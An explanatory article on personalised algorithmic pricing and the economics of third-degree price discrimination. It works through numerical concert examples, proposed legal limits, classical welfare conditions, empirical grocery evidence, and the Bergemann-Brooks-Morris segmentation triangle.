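# Does limiting personalised algorithmic pricing protect consumers? What the economics of price discrimination shows

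## What is feature-based pricing, and how can it be limited?

Feature-based pricing means setting each customer's price from data about that customer, such as location, device or purchase history. It developed from student and senior discounts, but an online shop has much more data about each visitor than a cashier can get from a student card. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), uses the term "personalised pricing" for using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual will spend. Campaigners call it "surveillance pricing", a term that also appears in some recent US laws and that the FTC used in 2024 when it ordered intermediary companies to report on the technology.

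Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe an early case in *Personalised Pricing*. In 2012, researchers found that the office supply chain Staples charged online visitors less if there was a competing shop within 20 miles of them. Few people will drive an hour to save a few dollars on printer paper, so Staples could charge more where competitors were far away. The rule also unintentionally made lower-income customers pay more on average.

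### Consumer surplus, profit and total welfare

Suppose a seller streams a concert online. A customer's willingness to pay is the highest price the customer would pay. Among this seller's customers, it is spread evenly from 0 to 10 dollars, with a thousand customers for each dollar of the range. At a price of p dollars, everyone willing to pay at least p buys, so the seller makes (10 − p) thousand sales. This relation between price and sales is the demand for the concert. The marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more customer, is practically zero.

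If everyone pays the same price p, called the uniform price, the seller's profit is p × (10 − p), in thousands of dollars like all the sums below. Profit is 24 at a price of 4 or 6 dollars and reaches its maximum of 25 at 5 dollars. A seller without competitors therefore charges 5 dollars and sells to half the market.

Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over everyone who buys. A fan who would have paid 9 dollars keeps 4, and one who would have paid exactly 5 keeps nothing. The five thousand buyers keep 2.50 dollars each on average, so consumer surplus is 12.5 thousand dollars. Adding the profit gives total welfare of 37.5 thousand dollars. At a price of zero, all ten thousand people would watch and total welfare would reach 50 thousand dollars. The missing 12.5 thousand dollars is what the concert would have been worth to the people willing to pay less than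 5 dollars.

In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) write the general straight-line demand function as a + bp, where p is the price, a is the size of the market and b, a negative number, is customers' sensitivity to price. With marginal cost c, the most profitable price is −a/(2b) + c/2. The concert has a = 10, b = −1 and c = 0, so its most profitable price is 5. If each viewer cost the seller 2 dollars, the price would rise by half that amount, to 6, and consumer surplus would fall to 8.

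### Three degrees of price discrimination

Price discrimination loosely means selling the same good to different customers at different prices, but this definition is too broad because a higher price may only reflect a higher cost, such as delivery to a remote address. In his survey *Price Discrimination*, Varian (1987) prefers George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when it sells similar goods at prices that are in different ratios to their marginal costs. Stigler gave the example of a book that sells for 15 dollars in hardcover and 5 in paperback, a gap too wide for the cost of binding to explain. Under this definition, an insurer that charges a riskier driver more is not discriminating as long as the premium follows the expected claims. The FTC makes a similar exception for insurance and credit in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized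 Pricing* (2026).

Varian notes that to price discriminate, a seller needs some market power, a way to sort customers and a way to stop those who pay less from reselling to the rest. Of these, the ability to sort has grown most in recent years, according to *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, a background note for the OECD (Gonzaga, 2018).

Economists still use a classification of price discrimination that Arthur Pigou published in 1920. In first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, the seller charges every customer exactly what they are willing to pay. The concert seller would then serve all ten thousand customers and earn 50, while consumer surplus would fall to zero. Total welfare would be at its maximum, so a verdict on price discrimination depends heavily on whether one judges it by consumer surplus or total welfare.

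Under second-degree price discrimination, every customer faces the same list of prices, and what each pays depends on the quantity or version they choose. For example, popcorn may cost less per gram in a large box. The seller needs no data about individual customers because they sort themselves through their choices.

Third-degree price discrimination means charging identifiable groups different prices for the same good when the difference does not reflect cost. Suppose the concert seller learns that the four thousand customers who would pay 6 dollars or more all watch on a television, and the other six thousand all watch on a phone. The most profitable prices are 6 dollars for television viewers, who all buy, and 3 dollars for phone viewers, half of whom buy. Profit rises from 25 to 33. Television viewers are the high-price group because they pay more than the uniform price of 5 dollars,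 and their surplus falls from 12 to 8. The surplus of phone viewers, the low-price group, rises from 0.5 to 4.5. Total consumer surplus stays at 12.5, with 4 moving from television viewers to phone viewers.

Real systems use many features. Das, Dhamal and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets*, put all customers with identical features into one segment, whose members pay the same price. For each segment, the seller picks the price that maximises the price times the share of the segment that would buy. If the features include neighbourhood, device, the site the visitor came from and every past purchase, a segment may hold a single person. Even then, the seller knows only what people with such features tend to pay, not what that person would pay. Two people with the same features can differ, just as some television viewers would have paid 10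 dollars and others only 6. This is therefore not first-degree discrimination, although some writers use "personalised pricing" to mean that.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes personalised pricing as an extreme form of third-degree discrimination, with a separate price for each combination of features. When a seller misclassifies customers, some get a bargain and others are priced out. These errors can shrink as profiles grow more detailed, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect pricing to move towards first-degree, or perfect, discrimination. Perfect discrimination remains a benchmark, since no seller is likely to reach it.

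### Personalised and dynamic pricing

People often confuse personalised pricing with dynamic pricing. *Update: dynamic pricing* (2025), from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, defines dynamic pricing as rapid and frequent price changes in response to demand conditions. A dynamic price generally depends on current bookings, remaining capacity and the time until the flight or hotel stay. Because it does not depend on who the buyer is, two people who look at the same seat at the same moment see the same price under purely dynamic pricing, but may see different prices under feature-based pricing.

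It can be hard for a shopper to tell whether a price changed because of market conditions or because of what the seller knows about them. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds that the fare has gone up. The fare may have risen because fewer seats are left or the departure date is closer, or because the airline has recognised a visitor who looked yesterday and is probably serious about buying. An airline may well adjust fares for both kinds of reason at once.

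Random price tests can be mistaken for personalised pricing. In 2000, Amazon customers noticed that DVD prices fell when they deleted their cookies. Amazon said it had been testing prices at random and refunded customers who had paid more. To account for such tests, researchers at Northeastern University, whose method Gonzaga describes, ran many identical user accounts side by side, because personal data cannot explain price differences between identical accounts.

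The boundary is partly a matter of convention. Varian counts charging different prices on different days of the week as third-degree price discrimination, because buyers can be grouped by the day they buy. The laws and proposals discussed here concern prices that depend on data about the customer.

### What a pricing system does

A feature-based pricing system first collects features. Gonzaga divides these into data that customers volunteer, such as a date of birth or a delivery address; data that the firm observes, such as past purchases or an internet address; and data that it infers, such as income or state of health. The seller can't observe willingness to pay, only whether a given visitor bought at a given price, so the system next predicts demand from many such observations.

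A pricing system might quote 4 dollars to 100 visitors and 6 dollars to another 100 with the same features. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second buy, a straight line through these two points implies that each extra dollar loses ten buyers per hundred. The system then uses the line to compute the most profitable price, which is 5 dollars. At this untested price, the line predicts revenue of 250 dollars per hundred visitors, compared with 240 at either price already tried. The system quotes 5 dollars to the next visitors and observes who buys. If only 42 in a hundred do, it updates the line and the price. With many features, the demand model is more complex, but the steps follow the same order.

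Dubé and Misra built such a system with ZipRecruiter, an online job marketplace whose customers are firms looking for staff. They quoted random monthly prices to new customers and trained a demand model on the responses. They then used the model to set a price for each combination of customer features. Because the model was uncertain, they chose the price with the highest expected profit across all the demand estimates that were plausible given the data, each weighted by its probability, rather than relying on the single best estimate. Finally, they tested these prices on a new sample of customers.

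Uncertainty can also work in the customer's favour. Gonzaga points out that a seller who overestimates someone's willingness to pay loses the sale, which is a reason to quote less than the estimate. Competition also gives sellers a reason to quote less.

### Four kinds of limit

Much of the pressure for limits comes from a sense that the practice is unfair. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in April 2016, and 72 per cent leaned towards prohibiting it. When the question described a personalised discount, about 65 per cent still found it unacceptable, and it hardly mattered whether the discount went to the respondent or to somebody else. These respondents were objecting to more than the effect on their own bills. A legislature could reasonably act on this view even if doing so cost consumers money, but it should know how much it would cost them.

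Proposals to limit feature-based pricing fall into four main kinds.

- **A ban on using personal data** takes the features away from the pricing system, for all goods or for some. Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have enacted laws against personalised pricing, and 24 states have proposed similar measures, according to the IAPP, in *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*.
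- **A similarity constraint** leaves the data in use and requires that similar customers pay similar prices. In the version of Das and colleagues, called α-fairness, two customers' prices may differ by at most a constant α times the distance between their features.
- **A cap on the range of prices** ignores how similar customers are and restricts how far apart any two prices may lie. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2022) on two forms of it, one that caps the difference between prices and one that caps their ratio.
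- **A group parity rule** requires equal or nearly equal prices, or sales, across groups such as men and women. New York has banned the "pink tax", a different price for similar products according to gender, since 2020. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) analyses a version under which individual prices may vary as long as every protected group faces the same distribution of prices.

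Rules that only require disclosure, such as the one the FTC proposed in August 2026, leave the seller free to set any price, so they belong to none of the four.

Under any of these limits, the seller still chooses its own prices, and it can narrow a gap by lowering the high price or raising the low one. We therefore need to know whether a limit raises total consumer surplus, compared with what the seller would otherwise charge, and which consumers gain or lose. The total doesn't show who gains, because a dollar of surplus adds the same amount to it whichever consumer receives it.

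The concert example shows how the answers can differ. The table compares the seller's most profitable response to each of two limits with what it would do without them.

| Rule | Price on television / phone | Surplus of television viewers | Surplus of phone viewers | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 / 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 33 |
| Ban on using device data | 5 / 5 | 12 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
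| Prices at most 2 dollars apart | 6 / 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 32 |

The ban costs the seller 8 and leaves consumers as a whole no better or worse off, because television viewers gain what phone viewers lose. The cap is worse for consumers, because the seller complies by raising the phone price and no customer gains. Raising that price by a dollar costs the seller only 1, while cutting the television price by a dollar would cost it 4 and attract no new buyers, since every television viewer already buys at 6. This result depends on the two groups being sharply divided at 6 dollars. If some television viewers had been unwilling to pay 6, a lower price would have brought in new buyers, and the seller might have met the cap partly by cutting the television price.

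Dubé and Misra note that economists have no general result on whether price discrimination by a monopolist helps or harms consumers, only conditions on the shape of demand under which it does one or the other. Market data do not always settle a particular case either. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) derives the whole set of changes in consumer surplus consistent with observed data, and the direction of the change is certain only when that set lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

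## When do consumers gain or lose from group pricing in the classical theory?

The classical theory of group pricing compares charging everyone the same price with charging each of a few fixed groups the most profitable price for that group. It assumes that the seller has no competitors, that nobody can switch groups or resell, and that every customer costs the same to serve. A rule that similar customers pay similar prices leads to prices between these two extremes, which need their own analysis.

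The seller never loses from being free to discriminate, since it could always charge both groups the same price. Separate prices normally hurt the group that is charged more and help the group that is charged less, because the uniform price lies between the two. Cowan (2013) explains in *Welfare-increasing third-degree price discrimination* that this holds as long as profit from each group has a single peak. If the uniform price were higher than both separate prices, the seller could earn more from each group by cutting it. The net effect on consumers depends on whether one group's gain is larger than the other's loss.

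Most of the literature studies how group pricing affects total welfare, which includes the seller's profit. Cowan's *Third-Degree Price Discrimination and Consumer Surplus* (2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2012) gives reasons to look at consumer surplus separately. Competition authorities sometimes use consumer surplus as their standard, and a monopolist's profit may go to foreign owners.

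The three examples below again use the online concert, which costs nothing to show to one more viewer. In each, the first group is adults, who demand (10 − p) thousand tickets at a price of p dollars, and the second group varies. Surplus, profit and welfare are in thousands of dollars and sales are in thousands of tickets, with figures for example C rounded.

| Example | Prices (adults / second group) | Adults' surplus | Second group's surplus | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total welfare | Sales |
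|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 5 / 3 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 8 |
| A, uniform | 4 / 4 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 32 | 52 | 8 |
| B, separate | 5 / 2 | 12.5 | 2 | 14.5 | 29 | 43.5 | 7 |
| B, uniform | 5 / 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 5 |
| C, separate | 5 / 4 | 12.5 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 110.0 | 14.1 |
| C, uniform | 4.5 / 4.5 | 15.1 | 32.0 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 107.9 | 13.5 |

### Straight-line demand

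In example A, the second group is students, whose demand is 6 − p. With separate prices, adults pay 5 dollars and students pay 3. A seller that must charge one price faces a combined demand of 16 − 2p and earns the most at 4 dollars. Under separate prices, adults lose 5.5 and students gain 2.5 compared with the single price, so consumers as a whole lose 3. The seller gains 2, and total welfare falls by 1.

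The seller sells eight thousand tickets whether it charges one price or separate prices. A monopolist with straight-line demand and no costs sells to half the people who would take the good for free. Half of the ten thousand adults plus half of the six thousand students makes eight thousand, and so does half of the sixteen thousand people in the combined market. Arthur Pigou proved more generally in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that, with straight-line demands and a constant marginal cost, separate prices leave total sales unchanged if every group still buys at the uniform price.

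Since the number of tickets stays the same, discrimination only changes who gets them. A thousand adults who would pay between 4 and 5 dollars stop watching, and a thousand students who would pay between 3 and 4 start. On average, each of these thousand tickets goes from someone who valued it at 4.50 dollars to someone who values it at 3.50. This causes the loss of 1 in total welfare, which economists call misallocation. Consumers lose more than that because they also pay the seller's extra profit of 2.

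For two straight-line demands with the same slope as these, consumers lose three quarters of the square of the gap between the separate prices. They lose 3 dollars when the gap is 2 dollars, but would lose only 0.75 dollars if it were 1 dollar.

Someone who cares about profit as well as consumers might still accept the trade. In *Good Data and Bad Data*, Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025) give consumer surplus and profit weights that sum to one. They find that with straight-line demand, discrimination raises the weighted sum only if the weight on consumer surplus is below 0.4. Example A gives the same threshold. Consumers lose 3 and the seller gains 2, so a dollar of profit would have to count for more than $1.50 of consumer surplus.

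### The output test

Pigou's case is a boundary case of a more general rule that price discrimination can raise total welfare only if it raises total sales. The rule goes back to Schmalensee's *Output and welfare implications of monopolistic third-degree price discrimination* (1980, published as an article in 1981). According to Miravete's *On Anticompetitive Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (2025), Schmalensee proved it for constant marginal cost and groups whose demands do not affect each other. Varian extended it in 1985 to groups whose demands do affect each other and to marginal costs that rise with output, and Marius Schwartz in 1990 to falling marginal costs.

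LibreTexts' *Welfare Effects*, an online textbook page, supports the rule with an example. Suppose a seller has sold concert tickets at different prices and people can now trade them. A student who paid 3 dollars for a ticket and values it at 3.50 could sell it to an adult who values it at 4.50 but would not pay 5, and both would be better off. Trading would continue until there was a single price, and every trade would add to welfare. A given number of tickets therefore produces the most welfare when everyone faces the same price, and price discrimination can make up for the misallocation only if it increases the number sold.

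Varian used a similar argument to set limits on the change in total welfare. People who buy only when prices differ were unwilling to pay the uniform price, so they value the good at no more than that price. People who stop buying had been paying the uniform price, so they value the good at least that much. The change in total welfare is therefore at most the change in total sales multiplied by the uniform price minus marginal cost. If sales do not rise, this upper limit is zero or negative.

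The change in total welfare also has a lower limit, which is found by multiplying each group's new markup over marginal cost by its change in sales and adding the results. This is because new buyers value the good at no less than the price they now pay, and those who drop out value it at no more than the price they now refuse. In example A, the lower limit is 3 × 1 − 5 × 1 = −2, the upper limit is 0, and the actual change is −1.

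The test is a much weaker guide to consumer surplus. Profit cannot fall when the seller is free to discriminate, so consumer surplus can rise only if total welfare rises by more than profit. In the earlier example with television and phone viewers, separate prices raised sales and total welfare, but the seller took the whole gain.

Total welfare can also fall when total sales rise. Suppose each group has constant elasticity, meaning that a one per cent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, show that separate prices then always increase total sales, but reduce total welfare if the two groups' elasticities differ by one or less, because the extra sales are too few to make up for the misallocation.

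According to Miravete, the American legal scholar Robert Bork argued in 1978 that courts could use the effect on output as a stand-in for the effect on consumer welfare. Bork relied on Joan Robinson's 1933 analysis to argue that price discrimination would probably raise output. His view helped turn opinion against the Robinson-Patman Act, the 1936 US law on price discrimination, which the authorities enforced less and less from the 1980s. But even if Bork was right about output, consumers would not necessarily gain.

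### When a uniform price drops a group

All of this assumes that both groups buy at the uniform price. In example B, the second group is schoolchildren, whose demand is 4 − p. With separate prices, adults pay 5 dollars and children pay 2. If the seller must charge one price and wants to sell to both groups, its most profitable price is 3.50 dollars, which earns 24.50. It earns 25 dollars by charging 5 and selling only to adults, so it chooses that instead.

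Here separate prices harm nobody. Adults pay 5 dollars in either case and keep a surplus of 12.5, while the children's surplus rises from zero to 2 and the seller earns 4 more. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Cowan (2007), in *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination with non-linear demand functions*, credits Jerry Hausman and Jeffrey Mackie-Mason with showing in 1988 that price discrimination can have this effect when it opens a new market.

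Consumers would do best if the seller charged everyone 3.50, which would give them a surplus of 21.25, compared with 14.5 under separate prices. But a law that requires a uniform price lets the seller choose that price, and this seller would choose 5 because that earns it 500 dollars more profit than 3.50 would.

With the adults in the example, the seller still sells to the second group only if its keenest member would pay more than about 4.14 dollars. This threshold also depends on group sizes, because a seller with many more adults has less reason to lower the price for children. Farboodi and colleagues give a condition that does not depend on size. When both groups have straight-line demand with the same slope, the highest willingness to pay in one group must be at least half of that in the other, which here means 5 dollars. Schoolchildren do not meet this condition, but students in example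 A do, at 6 dollars, so no seller would drop them however few they were.

Consumers can lose overall from separate prices even when those prices open a new market. Suppose the seller in example A also has a third group, with demand 2 − p. The best uniform price is still 4 dollars, at which the third group buys nothing. With separate prices of 5, 3 and 1 dollars, a thousand members of the third group buy and gain 0.5 in total. Total welfare rises from 52 to 52.5, but consumer surplus falls from 20 to 17.5, because the adults lose more than everyone else gains. Opening a market is certain not to harm consumers only if no existing customer pays more.

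### Why the shape of demand matters

When both groups buy at the uniform price, consumers can gain from group pricing only if at least one demand curve is not a straight line. Joan Robinson worked out the main idea in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). She distinguished convex demand, where each further price rise loses fewer buyers than the last, from concave demand, where each further rise loses more.

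Separate prices increase total sales if the low-price group has convex demand and the high-price group has concave demand. Each further price cut for the low-price group wins more buyers than the last, so the seller cuts further. Raising the price for the high-price group drives away more buyers with each step, so the seller stops sooner.

Cowan's 2009 paper applies this idea to consumer surplus in a diagram that starts with two straight demand lines and bends the high-price group's. In example A, suppose the adults' demand becomes more concave, but their sales at 4 dollars, and how much those sales respond to small price changes there, stay the same. The uniform price stays at 4, but the seller now gains less from raising the adult price. In the extreme case, all six thousand adult buyers would leave at any price above 4 dollars, so the seller keeps the adult price at 4, adults lose nothing,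 and students gain 2.5 as before. Somewhere between the straight line and this extreme, the effect on consumer surplus changes from a loss to a gain.

Convex demand in the low-price group can produce the same reversal. In example C, the second group is viewers abroad, whose demand in thousands is 24.64 × exp(−p/4) at a price of p dollars. At a price of zero, 24,640 would watch, and each extra dollar loses 22 per cent of those who remain. Raising the price from 4 to 5 dollars loses about two thousand buyers, but raising it from 9 to 10 loses fewer than six hundred. Among adults, each extra dollar always loses a thousand buyers.

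The seller's best separate prices are 5 dollars for adults and 4 for viewers abroad, and its best uniform price is 4.50, at which both groups buy. With separate prices, adults lose 2.6 and viewers abroad gain 4.3, so consumer surplus rises by about 1.6. The seller earns about 0.5 more. Total sales rise by about 565 tickets, so total welfare can rise under the output test, and it does, by 2.1. Varian's lower limit on the welfare change is also positive, at about 1.8.

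Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers turned Robinson's idea into general conditions for total welfare. They suppose that the law at first allows no difference between the two prices, then gradually allows a larger one. There is no misallocation at the uniform price, so the first small step raises total welfare only if it raises total sales. Sales rise if demand is more convex in the low-price group than in the high-price group. They measure convexity as the percentage by which the slope of demand flattens when the price rises by one per cent.

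If demand in the high-price group is at least as convex as in the low-price group at the uniform price, the first step does not raise total welfare. Under a technical condition that holds for most textbook demand curves, every later step lowers it, so total welfare is lower with separate prices than with a uniform price. This result applies to example A, where both demand curves are straight lines.

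Their condition for a gain uses pass-through, which is how much a monopolist's price rises per unit increase in its unit cost. Pass-through is 0.5 when demand is a straight line and 1 when demand is exponential. It is higher the more convex the curve that gives price as a function of sales. Total welfare rises if price minus marginal cost, multiplied by pass-through, is at least as large for the low-price group as for the high-price group, with both measured at the groups' separate prices. In example C, this product is 4 × 1 = 4 for viewers abroad and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for adults.

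Aguirre and colleagues also use a straight line and an exponential curve as their illustration, so their results show how far example C depends on its numbers. Replacing the 4 in the exponential function with another number makes that number the separate price for viewers abroad. Group pricing raises total welfare for any such price from 2.50 up to 5 dollars, however many viewers there are abroad. Above 5 dollars, viewers abroad, who have the more convex demand, become the high-price group, so group pricing lowers total welfare as long as both groups still buy at the uniform price.

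### Cowan's condition for consumer surplus

The condition for consumer surplus to rise is stricter. Cowan shows in his 2009 paper that discrimination raises consumer surplus if the ratio of pass-through to elasticity, at the uniform price, is at least as high in the low-price group as in the high-price group. Elasticity is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one per cent. It is always higher in the low-price group at the uniform price, which is why the seller wants to cut that group's price.

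The reason for the condition is easier to see if we treat the move to separate prices as a change in costs, as Cowan (2013) does. A seller serving only adults would charge 4.50 dollars if it received a subsidy of 1 dollar per ticket, and a seller serving only viewers abroad would charge 4.50 dollars if each ticket cost it 50 cents. Requiring a seller to charge both groups 4.50 dollars therefore has the same effect on prices as this subsidy and this cost, and lifting the requirement has the same effect as removing both.

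Removing the 1 dollar subsidy raises the adult price by half that amount, to 5 dollars, because pass-through is one half. Removing the 50 cent cost lowers the price for viewers abroad by the full 50 cents, to 4 dollars. Both prices change by 50 cents, but the rise affects between 5,000 and 5,500 adults and the cut benefits between 8,000 and 9,100 viewers abroad, so consumers as a whole gain.

The same steps lead to the general condition:

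- A small price change alters a group's surplus by the number of its buyers times the price change.
- The price change is pass-through times the imaginary change in cost.
- The best uniform price balances the two groups. The imaginary change in cost, multiplied by the number of buyers that one more dollar would lose, is the same for both. In example C it is 1 × 1,000 for adults and 0.50 × 2,000 for viewers abroad.

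Each group's gain or loss is therefore proportional to pass-through × (buyers ÷ buyers lost per dollar of price increase). The term in parentheses equals price divided by elasticity. Both groups start from the same price, so the relative size of their gains and losses depends only on pass-through divided by elasticity.

In example C, adults have an elasticity of 0.82 at 4.50 dollars, so their ratio of pass-through to elasticity is 0.5/0.82 = 0.61. Viewers abroad have an elasticity of 1.125 and a ratio of 1/1.125 = 0.89. The low-price group, viewers abroad, has the higher ratio, and consumers gain. In example A, both groups have a pass-through of one half, but elasticity at 4 dollars is 0.67 for adults and 2 for students. The ratio is therefore 0.75 for adults and only 0.25 for students, the low-price group, and consumers lose.

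This argument covers only a small first step away from the uniform price. Cowan adds a condition on the shape of demand that ensures consumer surplus keeps rising until the seller reaches its separate prices. Any demand curve with constant pass-through meets it, including both curves in example C. Consumers may still gain overall in some cases where the first step harms them, so a harmful first step doesn't prove that they lose. Cowan has a separate result that guarantees a loss. Under the same condition on shape, consumer surplus falls if neither demand curve is convex and the margin (price less marginal cost) multiplied by pass-through is no larger for the low-price group than for the high-price group at the separate prices.

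When one group's demand curve is a straight line and the other's is exponential, Cowan's condition for a consumer gain covers a narrower range of prices than the condition for total welfare. With the same demand from adults as before, consumers gain if the separate price for viewers abroad is between 3 and 5 dollars, whatever the size of that group. Cowan's condition guarantees this gain above about 3.33 dollars but does not always hold below that price. Between 2.50 and 3 dollars, total welfare rises, but whether consumers gain depends on the sizes of the groups.

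If pass-through is the same constant in both groups, the conditions for consumers to gain are hard to meet. Results that Cowan collects imply that total sales rise if pass-through is above one half, and that total welfare rises if it is above 1 and the separate prices are not far apart. Consumer surplus rises if the separate prices are fairly close and pass-through is above 2, meaning that a one-dollar cost increase raises the price by more than two dollars. Cowan finds it more plausible that consumers gain because the groups' demand curves differ greatly in shape, as in example C.

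### How common are the favourable shapes?

Whether consumers gain or lose depends on the shape of the demand curve and on how the groups differ. In a 2007 paper, Cowan considers a chain of shops in several towns. Each town has some customers who buy at any price up to a maximum and others who respond to the price, and the mix varies between towns. If all towns buy at the uniform price, charging each town its own price lowers total welfare for almost every demand curve that researchers commonly use, including straight-line, exponential, normal, logistic and constant-elasticity demand. Because profit rises while total welfare falls, consumer surplus also falls.

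Cowan's 2013 paper reaches the opposite conclusion for logistic demand, in which willingness to pay follows a bell-shaped distribution similar to the normal. Separate prices always raise total welfare if the groups differ only in their average willingness to pay, for example if everyone in one city would pay 2 dollars more than their counterpart in another. At the uniform price, a smaller share of the low-price group buys, and pass-through is higher where a smaller share buys, so the price cut is large compared with the price rise. Consumer surplus rises if fewer than half of each group buys over the whole range of prices, and falls if more than half of each does.

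In *A model of third-degree price discrimination with positive welfare effects*, Cowan finds that total welfare also rises for a family of demand curves in which both groups have the same highest willingness to pay but differently shaped demand. Consumers may still gain or lose when total welfare rises. Farboodi and colleagues study cases where better data either always raises or always lowers total welfare, and likewise for consumer surplus. They show that it can raise both, lower both, or raise total welfare while lowering consumer surplus, but it cannot raise consumer surplus while lowering total welfare.

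They also find that better data lowers both measures for a large class of demand curves. In this class, one group's demand is a scaled or shifted version of the other's, and willingness to pay has a distribution without heavy tails, such as the uniform or normal. The groups must also be similar enough that neither stops buying entirely when the seller charges the price that is most profitable for the other.

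A researcher who assumes a particular demand curve may therefore determine the result in advance. Miravete points out that anyone who fits straight lines to sales data will find that discrimination lowers total welfare, however consumers behave. He shows that for most other common curves, elasticity and convexity move in opposite directions, so these curves also predict losses. Logistic demand, usually called logit in applied work, is the notable exception and always predicts higher sales. Miravete warns that the wide use of logit models may give a false impression of strong evidence in favour of discrimination.

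To avoid this problem, Miravete estimated flexible demand curves from supermarket scanner data for 2008 to 2011, covering more than 160,000 combinations of store and product in ten product categories. He compared charging a single price across each chain with charging a separate price in each store, for nearly 23,000 combinations of chain and product. Store-level pricing would raise output in 26 per cent of these cases and total welfare in 19 per cent. In 76 per cent, total welfare might fall. Miravete did not report consumer surplus, but it can rise only where total welfare does.

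These figures are predictions based on the shape of demand near the best uniform price, because the chains charged nearly uniform prices. The data generally did not meet the technical condition that Aguirre and colleagues use to extend such local results to large price differences, so the figures are better evidence about modest price differences between stores than about large ones. They also cover only groceries, and demand for other goods may have a different shape.

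Once a seller has started to discriminate, economists can sometimes judge the effect on consumers without estimating a demand curve. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* does this using only prices and quantities from before and after the change, assuming that the seller chose its most profitable prices and that demand stayed the same. In example C, the seller earns 25 from adults at 5 dollars. It would have earned more by keeping them at the original price of 4.50 if more than 5,560 adults had been willing to pay that, so at most 5,560 of the 13,500 original buyers were adults. Applying the same reasoning to every price between 4.50 and 5 dollars shows that adults lost at most 2.6. The other buyers numbered at least 7,940 and saved 50 cents each, a gain of about 4.0. Consumers as a whole must therefore have gained at least 1.3, whatever the shape of demand.

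Similar reasoning shows that consumers as a whole lost at least $2,400 in example A. Five thousand adults still bought and paid a dollar more, so adults lost at least $5,000. Students gained at most $2,600, because the seller would have charged them more than $3 if enough of them had been willing to pay it.

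## What changes when a seller can divide customers as finely as its data allow?

The classical theory takes the groups as given, but a pricing system with data on many customer features can form them in many ways. It can split adults by neighbourhood, group some of them with students, or sort everyone by a score that predicts willingness to pay. In economics, a segmentation is any division of the whole market into segments, each with its own price.

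In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every combination of consumer surplus and profit that segmenting a market can produce.

### The surplus triangle

Their model has one seller without costs, and customers who each buy at most one unit. Data can in principle reveal exactly what each customer would pay. Three limits then hold for every segmentation:

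- Consumer surplus is at least zero, because nobody pays more than their willingness to pay.
- Profit is at least what the best uniform price earns, because the seller can always ignore the data.
- Consumer surplus and profit together are at most the total welfare when everyone buys.

The theorem is that every combination of consumer surplus and profit within these limits can be achieved by some segmentation. On a graph with consumer surplus on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis, these combinations fill a right-angled triangle. Perfect price discrimination is at the top corner. Along the bottom edge, profit is the same as under a uniform price, and consumer surplus runs from zero to all the surplus that remains after that profit.

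The standard example has equal numbers of customers who would pay 1, 2 or 3 dollars. Suppose there are six of each, 18 in all. At a uniform price of 2 dollars, the seller sells to 12 people and earns 24 dollars, while a price of 1 or 3 dollars would earn only 18. The six people who would pay 3 dollars gain a dollar each, so consumer surplus is 6 dollars. Per customer, that is a profit of 4/3 and a consumer surplus of 1/3. Total welfare would be 36 dollars if everyone bought, so the corners of the triangle are a profit of 36 with no consumer surplus, a profit of 24 with no consumer surplus, and a profit of 24 with a consumer surplus of 12.

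The following segmentation reaches the corner that is best for consumers.

| Segment | Customers who would pay 1 / 2 / 3 | Shares | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 6 / 2 / 4 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Upper | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Middle | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Whole market | 6 / 6 / 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | 24 | 12 |

The segments hold 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of customers. Everyone buys, the seller earns the same profit as before, and consumer surplus doubles to 2/3 per customer.

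The method is to build segments in which the seller has no reason to prefer a high price. In the mixed segment, a price of 1 dollar sells to twelve people, 2 dollars to six and 3 dollars to four, so each price earns 12 dollars. This requires half the segment to be willing to pay at least 2 dollars and a third to pay 3. The method adds customers in these proportions until one kind runs out, here those who would pay only 1 dollar, and then repeats the process with the people who remain.

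In an earlier version of the paper, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) show that this always works. The lowest price in each segment sells to everybody in it, so no possible sale is lost. The old uniform price is also among the seller's best prices in every segment, so total profit cannot rise.

The same three segments can also produce much worse results for consumers. If the seller picks the highest of its equally profitable prices in each segment, it charges 3, 3 and 2 dollars. It again earns 24 dollars, but consumer surplus is zero and only nine people buy. If it charges 2 dollars everywhere, consumer surplus is 6 dollars. The same data and the same profit can therefore result in a consumer surplus of 0, 6 or 12 dollars. Combinations higher up in the triangle come from segmenting some customers this way and charging the others the most they would pay.

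In the concert example, where willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 10 dollars, consumer surplus within the triangle can range from zero to 25 thousand dollars, compared with 12.5 thousand at the uniform price. Separating television and phone viewers gives one point inside the triangle, with a consumer surplus of 12.5 thousand dollars and a profit of 33 thousand.

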